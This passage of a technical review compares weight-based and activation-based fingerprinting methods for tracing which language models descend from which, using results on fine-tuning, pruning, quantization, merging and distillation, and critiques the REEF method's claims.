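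Zeng and colleagues ran the largest test of descendants, on 150 pairs of models. The 60 related pairs cover six kinds of further development, with ten pairs each: supervised fine-tuning, continued pretraining, reinforcement learning, upcycling, pruning, and the addition of images, video or sound. The 90 unrelated pairs come from ten independent models with about 7 billion parameters and ten with about 13 billion. The last column of the table shows how many related pairs each method detects when at most 1% of unrelated pairs are wrongly flagged as related.

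| Method | What it compares | AUC | Related pairs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | weights | 1.000 | 100% |
| HuRef | weights | 0.957 | 87% |
| Layer statistics (Yoon) | weights | 0.957 | 75% |
| Raw cosine | weights | 0.860 | 43% |
| REEF | activations | 0.778 | 30% |

The highest AWM score for an unrelated pair was 0.015. Even with no false alarms among the 90 unrelated pairs, the true false-alarm rate could still be around 3%, and the pairs overlap because they come from only 20 models. These limitations matter if the result might be used to support an accusation of theft.

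He and colleagues first tested their method on 29 pairs. The 15 related pairs, six of which involved pruning, quantization or similar changes, scored at least 0.911. The 14 unrelated pairs scored at most 0.229. On a larger set of 30 related and 90 unrelated pairs, a threshold of 0.9 correctly identified 90% of the related pairs and misclassified four of the unrelated pairs (4.4%). Two lists of eight independent random numbers would exceed that threshold only about once in 3,000 tries, so unrelated models evidently share some broad trends across depth. Eight numbers may be too few to identify one model among thousands, and He and colleagues say the risk of such collisions needs more study.

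### Continued training, pruning, quantization and merging

Ordinary fine-tuning barely affects any of these fingerprints. Continued pretraining on hundreds of billions of tokens is a harder test. Zeng and colleagues report most of these results as standard deviations from the average for unrelated models, which can be converted back to approximate scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was trained on a trillion more tokens than its base, has an AWM score of about 0.50 with it. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, trained on 5.5 trillion more, scores about 0.38. Both scores are far above 0.015, whereas HuRef can't distinguish either model from an unrelated one. Their gate-matrix scores are 0.986 and 0.973, so the spread of singular values seems to change much more slowly than the directions.

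Pruning that removes whole neurons or layers changes the shapes of the matrices. AWM still gives similarity scores of about 0.84 to 0.93 for the Sheared-LLaMA models, which researchers pruned from Llama 2 7B and, in most cases, trained further. The gate-matrix score between Mistral 7B and a version with 26 of its 32 layers is 0.92.

Quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits, had no visible effect on Trace at either 8 or 4 bits. The gate-matrix scores were 0.911 for an 8-bit model and 0.926 for a 4-bit one. It is odd that the 8-bit model scored lower, since 8-bit quantization changes the weights less, but the difference is small.

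The evidence on merging is weaker. Chen et al. merged two models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the result had a Trace score of 1.000 with the base and with both parents. An equally high score for every relative can show that a merged model belongs to a family, but not which models were merged. He et al. did not test merging. They did test changes aimed at their fingerprint, which lowered the score more than random changes of the same size and generally worsened the model's performance.

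### Activation CKA on the same models

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also traces which model came from which, but uses activations. It ran pairs of models on 200 questions and computed the ordinary linear CKA between their hidden states. Models derived from Llama 2 7B had an average CKA of 0.96 with it, compared with 0.24 for unrelated models. The table shows REEF's results for four descendants alongside AWM scores for the same models. The last two AWM scores are converted as above.

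| Descendant of Llama 2 7B | Tokens of further training | HuRef | AWM | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 370 million | 0.995 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.998 |
| Code Llama | about 500 billion | 0.255 | 0.71 | 0.995 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.226 | 0.71 | 0.996 |

Activation similarity holds up best in this table, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that weight-based fingerprints are fragile. But their strongest evidence, a raw cosine of only 0.025 between WizardMath and Llama 2, is doubtful because it is hard to reconcile with the HuRef and AWM scores. The two lists of weights may not have lined up, for instance because one model had a slightly larger vocabulary.

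REEF did much worse in later tests by other groups. Its AUC was 0.778 on the 150 pairs tested by Zeng and colleagues. On the 29 pairs tested by He and colleagues, its AUC was 0.886, while the gate-matrix method and an adapted version of HuRef both reached 1.000. Each group found its own method best or joint best, but both of these later groups found REEF less reliable than the weight scores.

The main problem in the larger test was that REEF gave unrelated models high scores. Unrelated pairs averaged 0.42 among the smaller models and 0.47 among the larger ones. At the smaller size, every pairing of Llama 1, Llama 2 and two versions of OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction of Llama trained from scratch, scored between 0.93 and 0.95. The AWM scores for the same pairs were at most 0.015.

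Chance similarity may inflate some of these scores. Random activations 4,096 wide would score about 0.95 on 200 inputs, according to the approximation for CKA's chance level. Real activations vary in far fewer directions, which lowers that figure. Zhang and colleagues also found that scores for unrelated models fell and then leveled off as they added inputs. Width and sample size can't explain the whole pattern, because Llama 2 and Mistral 7B are just as wide and scored only 0.35. But models whose activations vary in more directions will have a higher chance level, so debiased CKA would be a useful check.

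The two groups also disagree about the facts. Zhang and colleagues describe the similarity between Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA as low. The disagreement could come from differences in prompts, layers or software.

### Students that learn from a teacher's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. A student that starts from random weights may come to behave like its teacher without inheriting anything from its weights. Such a student would provide the cleanest test of what fingerprints detect, but none of these studies includes one.

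The nearest cases all involve inherited weights. Chen and colleagues and He and colleagues both compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen models and found scores of 0.999 and 0.985. The distilled model started as a Qwen model and was then trained on outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, but neither group compared it with DeepSeek-R1.

Llama 3.2 1B and 3B were pruned from a larger Llama model and then trained on the output probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter Llama. AWM gives the 3B model a score of about 0.30 with the 8B model. The 1B model scores only about 0.04, the weakest detection among the 60 related pairs, even though it was also trained on the 8B model's outputs.

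FuseLLM is the most informative case. Its developers started from Llama 2 7B and trained it to match the output probabilities of Llama 2, OpenLLaMA and MPT. The raw cosine similarity between FuseLLM's weights and those of Llama 2 is 0.9997, compared with 0.02 for OpenLLaMA. REEF's similarity scores for the same two pairs are 0.9996 and 0.67, and Zhang and colleagues take the 0.67 as a sign that REEF can identify OpenLLaMA as a source.

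A simple calculation shows otherwise. CKA is the cosine of an angle between two matrices of similarities, and such angles obey the triangle inequality. FuseLLM is 1.6 degrees from Llama 2 and 47.8 degrees from OpenLLaMA, so Llama 2 itself must be between 46.2 and 49.4 degrees from OpenLLaMA. Its CKA with OpenLLaMA on the same inputs is therefore between 0.65 and 0.69. Llama 2 would have scored about the same without learning anything from OpenLLaMA's outputs. (The scores for a second distilled model, FuseChat, are identical to three of the Sheared-LLaMA scores in the same table, which is probably a copying error.)

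A student trained from scratch should score close to zero on AWM and HuRef however well it imitates its teacher, because nothing would make it adopt the teacher's arbitrary coordinates. Scores from the methods based on norms and singular values are harder to predict. If teacher and student had the same architecture and a similar training recipe, their profiles across depth might match fairly well even without distillation. An experiment with small models would take little compute and should include a control student that learns from ordinary text.

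### Shared ancestry and similar representation

A score that successfully traces lineage must detect something that descendants inherit and unrelated models lack. AWM and HuRef detect the model's coordinates, meaning the role of each direction in the residual stream and which weights read from it. Random initialization sets these coordinates, and later training mostly preserves them. *SeedPrints* even reports tracing models back to their random initialization, distinguishing models that differ only in seed. The methods based on norms and singular values detect an inherited pattern in how these values vary across layers, which partly reflects the architecture and training recipe.

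Neither property requires similar representations. The models that Zeng and colleagues compared seem to include a related model whose representation has diverged and an unrelated model whose representation has become similar.

| Compared with Llama 2 13B | Relationship | AWM | Activation CKA (REEF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | descendant that also accepts images | 0.999 | 0.43 or 0.47 |
| OpenLLaMA 13B | trained separately | 0.005 | 0.96 |

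The CKA for LLaVA was converted from an absolute distance, so it could be either of two values. AWM ranks the descendant first, as a test of ancestry should, but a measure of representation would rank the unrelated model first if these CKA scores are right.

The CKA scores need checking before anyone relies on this example. LLaVA's weights are so close to Llama 2's that a CKA below 0.5 on plain text is surprising, and a difference in how the two models were run might explain it. The OpenLLaMA score may be inflated, as discussed above. But the methods also disagree on the ten upcycled models, where REEF's AUC was 0.508, almost the same as guessing, while AWM identified all ten.

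Different weight scores can also give different estimates of how much a descendant has changed. Chen and colleagues compared the top 256 output directions of matching matrices and averaged the cosines of the three largest principal angles, using the three layers that had changed most. This score was 0.82 between Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version but only 0.18 between Qwen3-4B and its "Thinking" version, although the lineage scores for both pairs were at least 0.998. As the share of an instruction dataset used to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B rose from 10% to 100%, the score fell steadily from 0.976 to 0.889.

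The low scores do not show that representations changed much. The score covers only the worst 3 of 256 directions, and averaging the worst 20 instead raises the 0.889 to 0.979. Storing Qwen2.5-7B in 4 bits, which is meant to leave its behavior largely intact, lowered the score to 0.36, the same as for versions of Qwen3-14B trained further on reasoning. Chen and colleagues did not measure activations, so their results don't show which of these changes affected what the models represent.
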